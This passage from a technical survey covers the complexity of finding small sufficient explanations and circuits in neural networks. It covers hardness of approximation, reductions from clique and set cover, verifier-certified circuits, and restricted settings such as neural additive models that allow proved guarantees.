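So four levels of gates need only three hidden layers.

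Marx (2017), in *Completely inapproximable monotone and antimonotone parameterized problems*, proves that fixed-parameter approximation is impossible for monotone circuits, again for every computable F. The result holds for circuits of unlimited depth unless FPT = W[P], a class that contains W[1] and W[2], and for circuits with four levels unless FPT = W[2]. Both assumptions are weaker than the one needed for dominating set, and the proof is much shorter.

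The reduction starts from a circuit C for which it is hard to decide whether k ones suffice to satisfy it, and builds a circuit C′ on the same features. Let k′ = F(k)·k, rounded up. The reduction colors the features with k′ colors in many ways, so that every set of k′ features has distinct colors in at least one coloring. C′ outputs 1 if, for every coloring, it is possible to pick at most k colors so that the features set to 1 with those colors satisfy C by themselves.

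If k features satisfy C, they also satisfy C′, because they have at most k colors in every coloring. Suppose instead that no k features satisfy C, and take any k′ features. In some coloring they all have different colors, so for any choice of k colors, at most k of the features have those colors, and these do not satisfy C. Hence no k′ features satisfy C′. No smaller set does either, because any set containing a satisfying set also satisfies C′. The minimum for C′ is therefore at most k if some k features satisfy C, and more than k′ otherwise.

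With 100 features, k = 2 and k′ = 10, about 84,000 random colorings are enough, and each needs 56 copies of C, one for every choice of at most two colors. The resulting circuit has 4.7 million copies of C but still only 100 features. Its size depends mostly on k′ and only logarithmically on the number of features, so it can be built in fixed-parameter time.

The construction turns hitting set, which has two levels, into a circuit with four levels. An F(k)-approximation is therefore impossible for monotone networks with three hidden layers, by the translation above, unless FPT = W[2]. Guruswami and colleagues choose the parameters of the construction more carefully and rule out much larger factors for four-level circuits, including n^α(k) for any computable α that tends to 0 as k grows, such as n^(1/√k). The loss here grows with a power of n, whereas it is at most logarithmic for one hidden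 layer.

Guruswami and colleagues give an algorithm for two hidden layers, where the circuit is an AND of conditions and each condition holds if at least one of several packages of features is entirely fixed. The algorithm discards packages with more than k features, since they can't be part of a solution of size k. It then repeatedly adds the package that satisfies the most new conditions. A solution with k features has only 2^k subsets, and each condition is satisfied by a package that is one of those subsets, so some package satisfies at least 1/2^k of the remaining conditions. About 2^k·ln n rounds are enough, each adding at most k features.

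With 10,000 features, 10,000 conditions, and k = 3, the algorithm returns at most 222 features. For k = 10, the bound exceeds 90,000, so returning all 10,000 features gives a better guarantee.

| Monotone network | Best general guarantee | Excluded in fixed-parameter time |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (AND of ORs) | about ln n, in polynomial time | any F(k), unless FPT = W[1] |
| Two hidden layers (AND of ORs of ANDs) | about 2^k·ln n, in fixed-parameter time | any F(k), unless FPT = W[1] |
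| Three hidden layers (AND of ORs of ANDs of ORs) | n, by returning every feature | n^α(k) for every α that tends to 0, unless FPT = W[2] |

The proof by Karthik C. S. and colleagues helps explain the jump between two and three hidden layers. It goes through a problem in which the features form k groups and many conditions each have a list of options. Each option names some acceptable features in every group. An option is met if the chosen set includes one of its acceptable features from every group, and a condition holds if at least one of its options is met. It is hard to distinguish cases where some choice of one feature per group satisfies every condition from cases where no such choice satisfies more than a tiny share ε of them.

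In the second case, a set of s features contains at most (s/k)^k ways to choose one feature from each group, and each choice satisfies at most a fraction ε of the conditions. Satisfying all the conditions therefore takes at least k·(1/ε)^(1/k) features. For k = 3 and ε = 1/1,000, that is at least 30 features instead of 3.

As a circuit, this is an AND of conditions. Each condition is an OR of options, each option is an AND of groups, and each group is an OR of acceptable features, so the circuit fits directly into three hidden layers. To fit it into one, we have to use the distributive law to rewrite each condition as an AND of ORs. A condition with B options becomes k^B ORs, which is 531,441 for k = 3 and B = 12. The lists of options must therefore be very short, roughly log n, which limits the gap possible with one hidden layer.

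Barceló and colleagues had already used parameterized complexity to show that some other explanation queries are harder for deeper networks than for shallow ones. Depth also matters for approximating small sufficient sets.

Allowing the extra factor T(k) in the running time makes little difference to the achievable accuracy, by a general result that Marx sketches. Suppose a fixed-parameter algorithm achieves some factor F(k). One could run it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stop each run after a fixed polynomial number of steps, and keep the smallest sufficient set found. If the run for the true minimum k finishes in time, the set kept is at most F(k) times the minimum size. If not, T(k) must be larger than the size of the network, so even the full input has a size bounded by a function of k. Either way, a polynomial-time algorithm would achieve some other factor that depends only on the minimum.

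### What a SAT solver adds

A SAT solver finds a satisfying setting of a Boolean formula or proves that there is none. Modern solvers often handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, although they take exponential time on some. Unlike a verifier, a solver can also search among sets. For a monotone network, or for any network with a single baseline, whether some k features suffice is itself a satisfiability question. With 1,000 features, a binary search over k finds the exact minimum in about ten solver calls. The limits on fixed-parameter algorithms given so far do not cover the solver's work, so they do not rule out this method.

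For robust sufficiency on unrestricted networks, the question is whether one can choose k features such that every completion keeps the predicted class. *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP* (de Haan and Szeider, 2013) defines a complexity class, ∃^k∀*, for problems of this form. Its model problem is to decide whether exactly k of the variables X can be set to 1 so that a formula holds for every setting of the variables Y. The paper proves that Shortest Implicant Core, the Σ2P-hard problem behind the robust theorem above, is complete for ∃^k∀* when the parameter is the size of the core.

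The problem stays complete if the parameter is the number of literals to remove from the given implicant. So it is no easier for someone who already has a sufficient set and only wants to know whether five more features can be removed.

The first of these results also holds for networks, by a short argument made here. The copying construction of Barceló and colleagues leaves k unchanged, so deciding whether a network has a robustly sufficient set of at most k features is hard for ∃^k∀*. On binary inputs the problem is also in ∃^k∀*, since one chooses at most k features and then considers every completion.

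Completeness is evidence that a single solver call can't solve the problem efficiently. One can always write a formula that covers every candidate set, with a separate copy of the network for each, but this takes 306,936 copies for two of 784 pixels and 2×10^22 for ten. A fixed-parameter translation would have to be far more compact. de Haan and Szeider show that if every problem in the class had such a translation into a satisfiability question, NP would equal coNP, which follows from the difficulty of checking alone.

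A translation into an unsatisfiability question is a more serious possibility, because checking a given set is itself an unsatisfiability question. They show that such a translation would give a subexponential-time translation into unsatisfiability for all formulas of the form "there is an X such that for every Y". Nobody has found one, but the assumption that none exists is less firmly established than NP ≠ coNP.

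An algorithm might also call the solver several times, with the number of calls depending only on k. *A Compendium of Parameterized Problems at Higher Levels of the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2019) counts problems solvable this way as reducible to SAT, and treats problems hard for ∃^k∀* as probably not reducible in this sense. In *Machine Characterizations for Parameterized Complexity Classes Beyond Para-NP* (2015), de Haan and Szeider compare the role of ∃^k∀* to that of W[1], which separates problems with fixed-parameter algorithms from those that probably have none.

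Some problems that look similar need only a few calls. One is deciding whether a formula in disjunctive normal form is equivalent to one of size at most k, which De Haan and Szeider solve in fixed-parameter time with k + 1 calls. A formula of size at most k mentions at most k variables. Each call can be used to find one more variable that affects the output, and if k + 1 are found, the answer is no. Otherwise, the function depends only on the variables found, so its values on their at most 2^k settings determine it.

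Finding the features that matter to the network does not narrow the search for a small explanation, because a network can have a sufficient set of three features for one input and still depend on all 784 features across other inputs.

Accepting a larger set does not make the problem easier either. Marx's colorings also work for Shortest Implicant Core, though the combination is this report's own. They require that adding a literal to an implicant leaves it an implicant. Assume that the literals of the given implicant are all positive, and let each have a feature x_i. The new network outputs 1 if, for every coloring, some choice of at most k colors passes a test. The test evaluates the formula with variable i replaced by x_i OR c_i if i has one of the chosen colors, and by c_i alone otherwise. Each test has its own features for the c_i and for the variables outside the implicant, so a completion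 can make several tests fail at once. Taking the AND of k′ + 1 such networks, which share only the x_i, ensures that a set of k′ features gains nothing by fixing these extra features.

At the all-ones input, the minimum robust set then has at most k features if a core of size k exists, and more than k′ = F(k)·k if none does. The argument is the same as for monotone circuits, with "is an implicant" replacing "satisfies C". Distinguishing these two cases is therefore hard for ∃^k∀*, for every computable F. If a fixed-parameter algorithm could translate even this approximate question into a single unsatisfiability question, the same unlikely subexponential translation would exist.

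## Hardness of finding small circuits inside a network

Instead of asking which input features fix a decision, one can ask which of the network's internal units produce it. Researchers who reverse-engineer trained networks call such a group of units a circuit, and they usually prefer small circuits because these are easier to understand. (A circuit in this sense is part of a neural network, unlike the Boolean circuits of earlier sections.)

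*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) defines a circuit as a set of units, including all the input and output units, together with the connections among them. A circuit is locally sufficient for an input x if it gives the same output as the full network on x, and globally sufficient if it does so on every binary input.

A sufficient circuit keeps the whole input and sets the outputs of the omitted units to 0, whereas a sufficient feature set keeps the whole network and lets the omitted features take other values. Local sufficiency of a circuit is therefore much like baseline sufficiency with an all-zeros baseline, applied to units instead of features. Running a circuit once on the input shows whether it is locally sufficient, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a circuit of at most a given size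 exists is NP-complete. A SAT solver can therefore search for small local circuits. The global version is Σ2P-complete, because the chosen circuit must match the network on every input.

### A reduction from clique

The NP-hardness proof turns a graph and a number k into a network with one input unit, one unit per vertex, one unit per edge and one output unit. Each vertex unit copies the input. Each edge unit computes relu(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of its two endpoints' units, so it outputs 1 only if both units are present and active. The output is 1 if the number of active edge units is at least k(k − 1)/2, the number of edges in a clique of k vertices. A graph with fewer edges has no such clique, so the proof can exclude it.

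On the input 1, every unit is active and the full network outputs 1. A sufficient circuit needs k(k − 1)/2 edge units and all of their endpoints. These edges have at least k distinct endpoints, and exactly k only if they form a clique. Therefore, a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exists if and only if the graph has a clique of size k.

For the earlier graph, in which a, b and c are all joined to one another and d is joined only to c, the network with k = 3 has ten units. The triangle gives a sufficient circuit of eight units: three vertices, three edges, the input and the output. Choosing the edges a–b, a–c and c–d instead would require all four vertex units, making nine units in total.

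The network always has four layers, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. Finding a clique of k vertices is W[1]-hard, so the circuit problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm unless FPT = W[1]. This holds even if the parameter combines the network's depth, largest weight and largest bias with the circuit's depth, width and size. It also holds for global circuits.

This list does not include the width of the full network. If the network's width and depth are both small, it has few units, and one can try every subset of them. The theorems do not settle the case where only the width is small.

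### Which approximations the proofs exclude

The clique reduction implies little about how hard it is to approximate the minimum circuit size, because any k(k − 1)/2 edge units, with their endpoints and the input and output units, form a sufficient circuit less than three times the minimum size.

Adolfi and colleagues use a second reduction, from vertex cover, to rule out a polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme would provide, for every ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation factor of 1 + ε. The result therefore excludes factors sufficiently close to 1 but leaves open a factor of 2. Keeping every unit is already within a factor of 2 of the minimum on the networks in this proof. If the graph has E edges, a sufficient circuit is meant to need 2E + 2 units plus a vertex cover, and the full network has at most 4E + 2 units if every vertex has an edge.

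The proof also relies on a convention that the formal definition does not state, namely that a unit counts as inactive once all the units feeding it are deleted. If deleting a unit only set its output to 0, one could delete all the vertex units and the units that read them without changing anything, because they already output 0 on the input used. The NOT units in the next layer output 1 even with no input, so E + 2 units would suffice for any graph.

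A different construction needs no such convention and excludes much larger factors. It is not in their paper, and it adapts the padding argument for features. Let φ be a formula with n variables and m clauses, each with three different variables. The network has one input unit, which is set to 1, and two hidden layers:

- The first hidden layer contains units t, u1, …, un and v1, …, vK, which all copy the input.
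- In the second, each clause has seven units, one for each setting of its variables that makes it true. If the setting makes p of the variables 1, the unit computes relu(t + (sum of their u's) − (sum of the clause's other u's) − p).
- The second layer also contains w = relu(v1 + … + vK − (K − 1)).
- The output is 1 if m·w plus the sum of the clause units exceeds m − 1.

Keeping u_i represents setting variable i to 1, and deleting u_i represents setting it to 0. A clause unit outputs 1 if the values set by the u's match its own setting, and 0 otherwise. At most one of a clause's seven units can match, so a satisfied clause cannot make up for an unsatisfied one. Deleting t, w, a v-unit or a clause unit never raises the final sum.

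If φ is satisfiable, the smallest sufficient circuit has at most n + m + 3 units: the input, the output, t, the u's of the true variables, and one unit per clause. If φ is unsatisfiable, every sufficient circuit contains w and all the v's, so the minimum is K + 3. For example, with 20 variables, 80 clauses and K = 10,000, the network has 10,584 units, and the smallest sufficient circuit has either at most 103 units or exactly 10,003.

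For every ε > 0, choosing K to be a large enough power of the formula's size shows that it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest sufficient circuit within a factor of N^(1−ε), where N is the number of units. The result also holds for global circuits, because every circuit outputs 0 on the input 0, as the full network does.

Adolfi and colleagues also list two other kinds of approximation as impossible. One is an additive guarantee, which would keep the circuit within a fixed number d of units of the minimum. For local circuits, such a guarantee would give an approximation scheme. One could first try all circuits of up to d/ε units. If none works, the minimum is larger than d/ε, so the extra d units are less than a fraction ε of it. Ruling out an approximation scheme therefore also rules out additive guarantees.

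The paper sketches an argument that, under standard assumptions, rules out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm: those that run in polynomial time and err on only a few inputs, those that run in polynomial time and are correct with high probability, and those that are always correct and usually fast. The argument covers only algorithms that solve the problem exactly, so it does not apply to those that may return slightly larger circuits.

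### Other questions about circuits

The paper studies several related searches, some of which have stronger approximation results.

| What to find, for one input | Exact problem | Approximation factors the paper excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | NP-complete | factors close to 1, unless P = NP |
| Fewest units whose removal changes the output (ablation) | NP-complete | every constant, unless FPT = W[1] |
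| Fewest units to fix at a given value so that the output changes (clamping) | NP-complete | every constant, unless FPT = W[1] |
| Fewest units that produce another input's output when they take their values from it (patching) | NP-complete | every constant, unless FPT = W[1] |
| Fewest units that include a member of every sufficient circuit (necessary circuit) | NP-hard, in Σ2P | every constant, unless P = NP |

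The necessary circuit result makes sense only if input and output units are excluded. Every sufficient circuit contains these units, so any one of them would otherwise be a solution by itself.

The constant-factor results for ablation, clamping and patching are proved by reductions from dominating set. These reductions preserve solution size, so the stronger logarithmic and fixed-parameter limits for dominating set, given in the previous section, also apply to these problems.

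Adolfi and colleagues also apply their methods to robustly sufficient sets of input features. They show that finding a minimum set is NP-hard and W[1]-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. A separate reduction from dominating set shows that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant approximation factor unless FPT = W[1]. This reduction uses the hitting set network described in the previous section, with zeros and ones swapped and a layer of NOT units added. The results described earlier for unrestricted networks exclude much larger, polynomial factors, but they use more complicated networks.

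One of the problems Adolfi and colleagues study is easy. It is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one unit whose removal would make it insufficient. Suppose the units are deleted in some fixed order. Deleting none preserves the output, and deleting all of them is assumed to change it, so a binary search can find a point where deleting one more unit changes the output. This takes about ten runs for 1,000 units. But the resulting circuit may contain any number of useless units, and may even be the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which delete components one by one while the behavior changes little, succeed partly because they solve this easier problem well.

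### Circuits with certificates

Testing a circuit on a few inputs does not show that it matches the network on similar ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove agreement over a whole region. A circuit C of a network G is input-robust on a region Z if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_C and f_G are the output scores and the omitted units have fixed values, such as 0. To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. A second property, patching robustness, keeps the circuit's input fixed but lets the omitted units take any combination of values that they take together on some input in a region.

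The experiments used small image classifiers from the verification literature. The components were single neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other datasets. The procedure deleted components one by one, as described earlier for features. The table compares the results of checking sampled inputs with those of proving input robustness, averaged over 100 batches of images.

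| Dataset | Size with sampling | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits are robust because the procedure removes a component only after proving that the circuit stays robust without it. This requires only about one to three extra components, but certification takes between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling takes less than a second. Proving patching robustness takes up to 90 minutes.

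These proofs show that a circuit agrees with the network, but not that it is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy network that computes x2 as the XOR of six components, including v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1 and v4 = x1 XOR x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 and fails if any single component is removed, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves {v1}, which still computes x2. The circuit {v2, v4} also computes x2, and no proper subset of it does, but it is twice the minimum size.

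Removing components one at a time can leave a much larger circuit than necessary. In another example, the output unit adds a unit equal to x and m pairs of units. Both units in a pair equal relu(x) but enter the sum with opposite signs, so they cancel out, and the unit equal to x and the output unit are enough. But deleting any single unit changes the result, so the procedure keeps all 2m + 2. With 500 pairs, it returns 1,002 units instead of 2.

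As with features, the procedure returns an irreducible circuit if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues state that the test has this property when it combines input and patching robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of unit values from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on a single input there. The last condition is very restrictive because, in a layered network whose units can all be patched, the first layer's values determine those of every later layer. The condition therefore fails unless the later units are constant over the region.

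For components in a single layer, one can easily avoid this by letting each omitted unit vary independently over an interval that contains all its values on the region. Adding a unit to the circuit then only restricts the values that unit can take, so a circuit that passes the test still passes with more units. However, this test is stricter and may require larger circuits.

The same property would also give a lower bound on the minimum size, through what Hadad and colleagues call blocking sets. A blocking set, the counterpart of a contrastive set, is a set of components whose removal from the full network makes the test fail. A smallest collection that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far is no larger than the smallest circuit. If that collection passes the test, it is a minimum circuit. Searching for larger and larger blocking sets eventually finds a minimum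 circuit, but 100 components already give 166,750 sets of up to three, and checking each set takes a verification query.

Without the property, the bound can be far too high. In the example with 500 pairs, each unit is a blocking set by itself, so the method would give a lower bound of 1,002, although two units suffice.

In experiments by Hadad and colleagues with blocking sets of at most three components, no circuit was smaller than its bound, and some matched it exactly. When the property holds, such a match proves that the circuit is as small as possible. But they do not prove an approximation factor in advance, so a user can judge how close a circuit is to the minimum size only after computing the bound for that case.

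## Restricted problems with proved guarantees on size

The hardness theorems concern algorithms that must find a set explaining one particular decision, for any network and any input. Guarantees on size become possible if the set only has to work on average over a dataset, if the network cannot combine features, or if the algorithm may fail on some inputs.

### One feature set for a whole dataset

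Bassan, Huang and Katz look for a single set of features that explains a classifier across a distribution of inputs. They score a set S by v(S), the average of Pr(S) over inputs from that distribution. If the features are independent, v(S) is the probability that a random input keeps its class when one redraws the features outside S. A global sufficient set at threshold δ is a set with v(S) ≥ δ. For contrastive sets, the score is

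c(S) = 1 − v(all features outside S),

the probability that redrawing the features in S changes the class.

This drops the requirement to explain one given decision. The hard networks for probabilistic sufficiency behave unusually at the all-ones input, and that single point barely affects an average over all inputs. For one decision, the same paper proves hardness even with a single data point.

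The guarantees depend on how much a feature adds to a set. A score is submodular if a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it, and supermodular if it never adds less. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), with all eight inputs equally likely, the scores are:

| S | v(S) | c(S) |
|---|---|---|
| no features | 0.531 | 0 |
| {1} | 0.813 | 0.375 |
| {2} or {3} | 0.563 | 0.125 |
| {1,2} or {1,3} | 0.875 | 0.438 |
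| {2,3} | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 0.469 |

Feature 2 adds 0.031 to v on its own, 0.063 once S contains feature 1, and 0.125 once S contains both other features. For c, the gains in these three cases are 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031.

Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that v is always supermodular and c always submodular when the features are independent. For two binary features i and t, let g_ab be the probability of class 1 when i = a and t = b. Adding i to S changes the gain from t by a positive multiple of the average of

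(g11 − g10 − g01 + g00)²,

which cannot be negative. The expression in brackets measures how far the two features interact, so v is supermodular because features can be worth more together than apart.

The result can fail when features are correlated. In the paper's example, f = x1 and the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Adding feature 2 to an empty S raises v by 0.08, because feature 2 helps predict feature 1, but adding it has no effect on v once S contains feature 1.

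### The greedy guarantee for contrastive sets

Greedy selection works here much as it does for shallow monotone networks, except that each step adds the feature that raises c most, until c reaches δ. If some set of k features reaches δ, then by submodularity one of them closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to δ at each step, so after t steps the gap is at most δ·e^(−t/k).

Bassan, Huang and Katz take the distribution from a dataset D and state a factor of O(ln|D|), citing a theorem of Wolsey. The factor also follows directly because, with independent features, every value of c is a multiple of 1/|D|². A gap smaller than that must be zero, so greedy selection needs at most about 2k·ln|D| features. The threshold must be achievable. For two classes, this means it is at most 1/2, because redrawing every feature changes the class with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs in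 class 1.

The guarantee is trivial for a dataset whose features are exactly independent, which the paper does not mention. Every combination of the values that occur must then appear in the data, so m features that vary need at least 2^m rows. A dataset of 60,000 rows can have at most 15 such features. Returning all of them is within a factor of log2|D|, or about 1.44·ln|D|, of the minimum. Trying every subset finds the exact minimum, and there are at most |D| subsets to try.

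The greedy argument is more useful if one specifies each feature's probabilities and estimates c by sampling. To estimate c(S), one draws an input, redraws the features in S, and runs the network on both versions. Suppose some k features reach a score of 0.4, and 0.39 is acceptable. Greedy selection then needs at most k·ln(40) features, rounded up, which is 37 for k = 10. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the errors lower the score reached by at most 2ke. Bassan, Huang and Katz leave open how sampling error affects their guarantees. This weaker guarantee still holds with sampling error because it allows the score to fall slightly short.

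They also claim a matching lower bound for datasets with correlated features, using a reduction from a version of set cover, but the reduction does not work. It represents each set S_j by two data points of different classes that differ exactly on the features in S_j. That pair contributes to c(S) only if S contains all of S_j. The score therefore counts the sets S_j contained in S, whereas set cover requires counting the elements that the chosen sets cover.

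### When the curvature term makes the guarantee useless

For sufficient sets, greedy selection can go wrong because features may have little value until others join them. The paper's factor therefore has an extra term based on curvature, which compares a feature's first gain, when S is empty, with its last gain, when S contains all the others. The stated factor is

The proved guarantee on size is O( 1/(1 − κ) + ln( v(all) / min v({i}) ) ), where κ = 1 − min (last gain of i / first gain of i).

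The formula cannot be right as printed. With a supermodular score, the last gain is at least as large as the first, so the curvature term is at most 1. With two classes, v is always at least 1/2, so the logarithm is at most ln 2. The formula would therefore give a constant factor for every two-class problem.

A counterexample has 100 alarm features, each of which is 1 with probability 1/10,000, and two other features, x1 and x2, each of which is 1 with probability 0.501. All features are independent. The classifier outputs 1 if any alarm is 1, and x1 XOR x2 otherwise. The set {x1, x2} has a score just above 0.99, but either feature alone adds only about 0.000002, while each alarm adds about 0.00005. At a threshold of 0.99, greedy selection therefore takes all 100 alarms first, which brings the score to only 0.505, and then adds x1 and x2. It returns 102 features when two are enough. The ratio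 of the greedy set's size to the minimum grows without limit as the alarms become more numerous and rarer and the probabilities for x1 and x2 get closer to 1/2.

The ratio in κ appears to be inverted. Let r be the largest value of last gain divided by first gain. In the greedy argument, one of the k features in the best set closes at least 1/(rk) of the gap, so the guarantee is r times weaker than for contrastive sets. In the three-feature example, r is 4. In the alarm example, r is about 250,000, and the bound is far worse than the one obtained by returning all the features. For an exact XOR of fair coins, the first gain is zero, so there is no bound.

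The paper tries to avoid zero gains by removing redundant features beforehand, assuming that a feature with no first gain is redundant. The assumption is true for c but not for v, since neither feature of an XOR has a first gain but both are essential. The bound for sufficient sets is therefore useful only when every feature that matters also has a noticeable effect on its own.

Removing features can work better than adding them. In the alarm example, starting from the full set and always removing the feature whose removal has the least effect ends at {x1, x2}. But in general, this method guarantees only an irreducible set.

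These theorems apply to any network, including large trained ones, but they assume that the input features are independent. Neighboring pixels and the words of a sentence are far from independent, and redrawing them independently produces unrealistic inputs. Using a single set of pixels for all images also makes little sense when the object can appear anywhere in the frame.

Some global questions are still hard. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, by Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, studies conditions that guarantee a given class for every input that meets them. In one of its examples, a loan classifier approves every applicant who has stable employment and either debt with a good credit history or no debt with a poor one. For neural networks, checking such a condition is coNP-complete. Deciding whether it is also as general as possible, meaning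 that no valid condition covers the same inputs and more, is complete for Π2P, the class of problems whose complements are in Σ2P. The global problem of Bassan, Huang and Katz is easier because it averages over inputs instead of requiring a guarantee for every input.

### Networks that add up one feature at a time

A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds the results:

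score(x) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn),

with class 1 if the score is at least 0. Practitioners use such models mainly for tabular data, because they can plot each f_i as a curve. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, give an algorithm that finds a minimum robustly sufficient set for these models.

Suppose x has class 1 and each free feature may move by at most ε. Let the drop d_i be the most that feature i can lower the score:

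d_i = f_i(x_i) − (the smallest value of f_i within ε of x_i).

Because the features contribute separately, all the free features can lower the score by their maximum amounts at the same time. A set S is therefore sufficient exactly when the drops of the features outside S add up to at most score(x). Freeing features in order of increasing drop, until the next would push the total above score(x), leaves the smallest possible number of features in S. This method requires a region in which each feature moves independently of the others. In a Euclidean ball, changing one feature more leaves less room to change the others, so the largest total drop is no longer the sum of the individual drops.

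For example, suppose the score is 100, one feature has a drop of 100, and a hundred others have a drop of 1 each. Fixing the first feature is enough, since the others can lower the score by at most 100. The usual deletion procedure might free that feature first and then have to keep the other hundred, which form an irreducible set a hundred times the minimum size. Sorting the features by drop prevents this.

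Finding the drops is the difficult step, since f_i is a neural network and its minimum may be hard to locate. For each feature, the algorithm starts with an interval known to contain the minimum, uses a verifier to check whether f_i stays above the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the minimum. It repeats this until the intervals for different features no longer overlap, which gives the order of the drops without their exact values. It then uses binary search over that order to look for the smallest sufficient set, testing each candidate with the verifier on the full model.

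If an interval starts with width 10 and must shrink to 0.01, each feature needs about ten calls. A model with 32 features then needs about 320 calls on the small networks and five on the full model. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues describe the number of calls as logarithmic, but for the first stage this assumes one processor per feature. The total number of calls still grows in proportion to n. The method helps because most calls are on a network with a single input, which is usually much easier to verify.

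They compared the method with the deletion procedure on three standard datasets, using the same verifier. One version of the deletion procedure tried the features in a fixed order, and the other tried them in order of sensitivity. The table gives the average size and time per explanation.

| Dataset | Minimum set | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
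| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

Because the minimum is known here, the table shows how much larger irreducible sets can be on trained models. With the better order, their average size is about four times the minimum on Breast Cancer, 1.7 times on FICO HELOC, and almost equal to it on CREDIT. The new method is much faster on two datasets but slower than both alternatives on FICO HELOC.

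The verifier also matters for correctness. Replacing each call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of the curve produced explanations in only 5 to 7 seconds, and they were smaller, averaging 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on FICO HELOC. But only 31% and 25% of them, respectively, were sufficient, because sampling missed low points of some curves and made features look safe to free when they were not.

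In additive models, choosing the features is no longer difficult, but checking whether a set of them is an explanation remains hard in the worst case. A single number can encode many bits, so even a network with one input can represent a large formula. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use this to show that finding the minimum size is still NP-hard. But given a perfect verifier, their algorithm needs a number of calls at most proportional to the length of the model's description. For unrestricted networks, no polynomial number of calls is enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

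The problem becomes hard again when the architecture is relaxed slightly. Refaeli and colleagues prove that it is Σ2P-hard for sums of parts that each depend on a constant number of features. Large image classifiers and language models combine features in almost every layer, so the guarantee does not cover them. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also say that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art models.

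### Guarantees for most inputs

An algorithm with an average-case guarantee explains individual decisions of an unrestricted network but may fail on a small share of inputs. *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) proves such a guarantee for independent, uniformly random binary features. Suppose every input has a robustly sufficient set of at most k features. For all but a share α of inputs, the algorithm returns a set that preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − ε. The size of the set is polynomial in k, 1/ε and 1/α, and the running time is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features. The algorithm only has to run the classifier and does not need access to its weights.

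The algorithm follows a path through a decision tree without building the whole tree. If every input has a sufficient set of at most k features, a classic argument shows that a tree of depth at most k² computes the classifier exactly. Any sufficient set for class 1 and any sufficient set for class 0 must require different values of some feature, since otherwise one input could satisfy both. Reading all the features of one class-1 set therefore reads at least one feature from every class-0 set, so at most k rounds are needed. The features on an input's path through the tree are sufficient for its class. For k = 10, that is at most 100 features, but the tree might have up to 2^100 leaves. Blanc, Lange and Tan grow an approximate tree only along the given input's path, so the tree's total size does not matter.

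This is consistent with the hardness of probabilistic sufficiency because the hard inputs are very rare. In the earlier example with 25,764 features and a formula on 20 variables, each variable is an AND of eight copies. All 20 ANDs are 0 on a random input with probability about 0.92, and the classifier then outputs 0. For these inputs, the empty set preserves the decision with probability about 0.92. The all-ones input, which encodes the satisfiability question, is one of 2^25,764 inputs.

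This guarantee is weak for a trained network, because the inputs people care about are also rare among random inputs. There are about 10^236 black-and-white images of 784 pixels, so 60,000 images of digits make up about one part in 10^231 of them. The algorithm could fail on every digit and still satisfy the theorem. It is also unclear whether large networks have small robustly sufficient sets for every input when the other features may take any values.

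### Small certificates from queries to the network

In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study how many runs of a classifier it takes to explain its decision on any given input, rather than on a random one. They again assume that every input has a robustly sufficient set of at most k features, and they require the explanation to be such a set.

A classifier is monotone if switching a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0. For monotone classifiers, deleting features one at a time solves the problem with n runs of the classifier. Suppose the deletion ends with an irreducible set S for an input of class 1, and consider a second input with ones exactly on S. Any sufficient set for the second input must contain all of S, because otherwise a proper subset of S would be sufficient for the original input. By assumption, the second input has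 a sufficient set of at most k features, so S has at most k features too. The argument for class 0 is the same with zeros and ones exchanged.

Their main theorem reduces the number of runs to order k^8·log n, and they show that at least order k·log n are necessary. This improves on plain deletion only when k is very small. With a million features, plain deletion needs a million runs, while k^8·log2 n is about 5,000 for k = 2 and about 2 billion for k = 10.

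This does not contradict the hardness of finding small sets in monotone networks, because k here is a bound for all inputs, not the minimum for the given input. In the star graph described earlier, the center alone explains the all-ones input, but the input with ones only on the outer vertices needs all of them. The theorem therefore guarantees no set smaller than that, even for the all-ones input.

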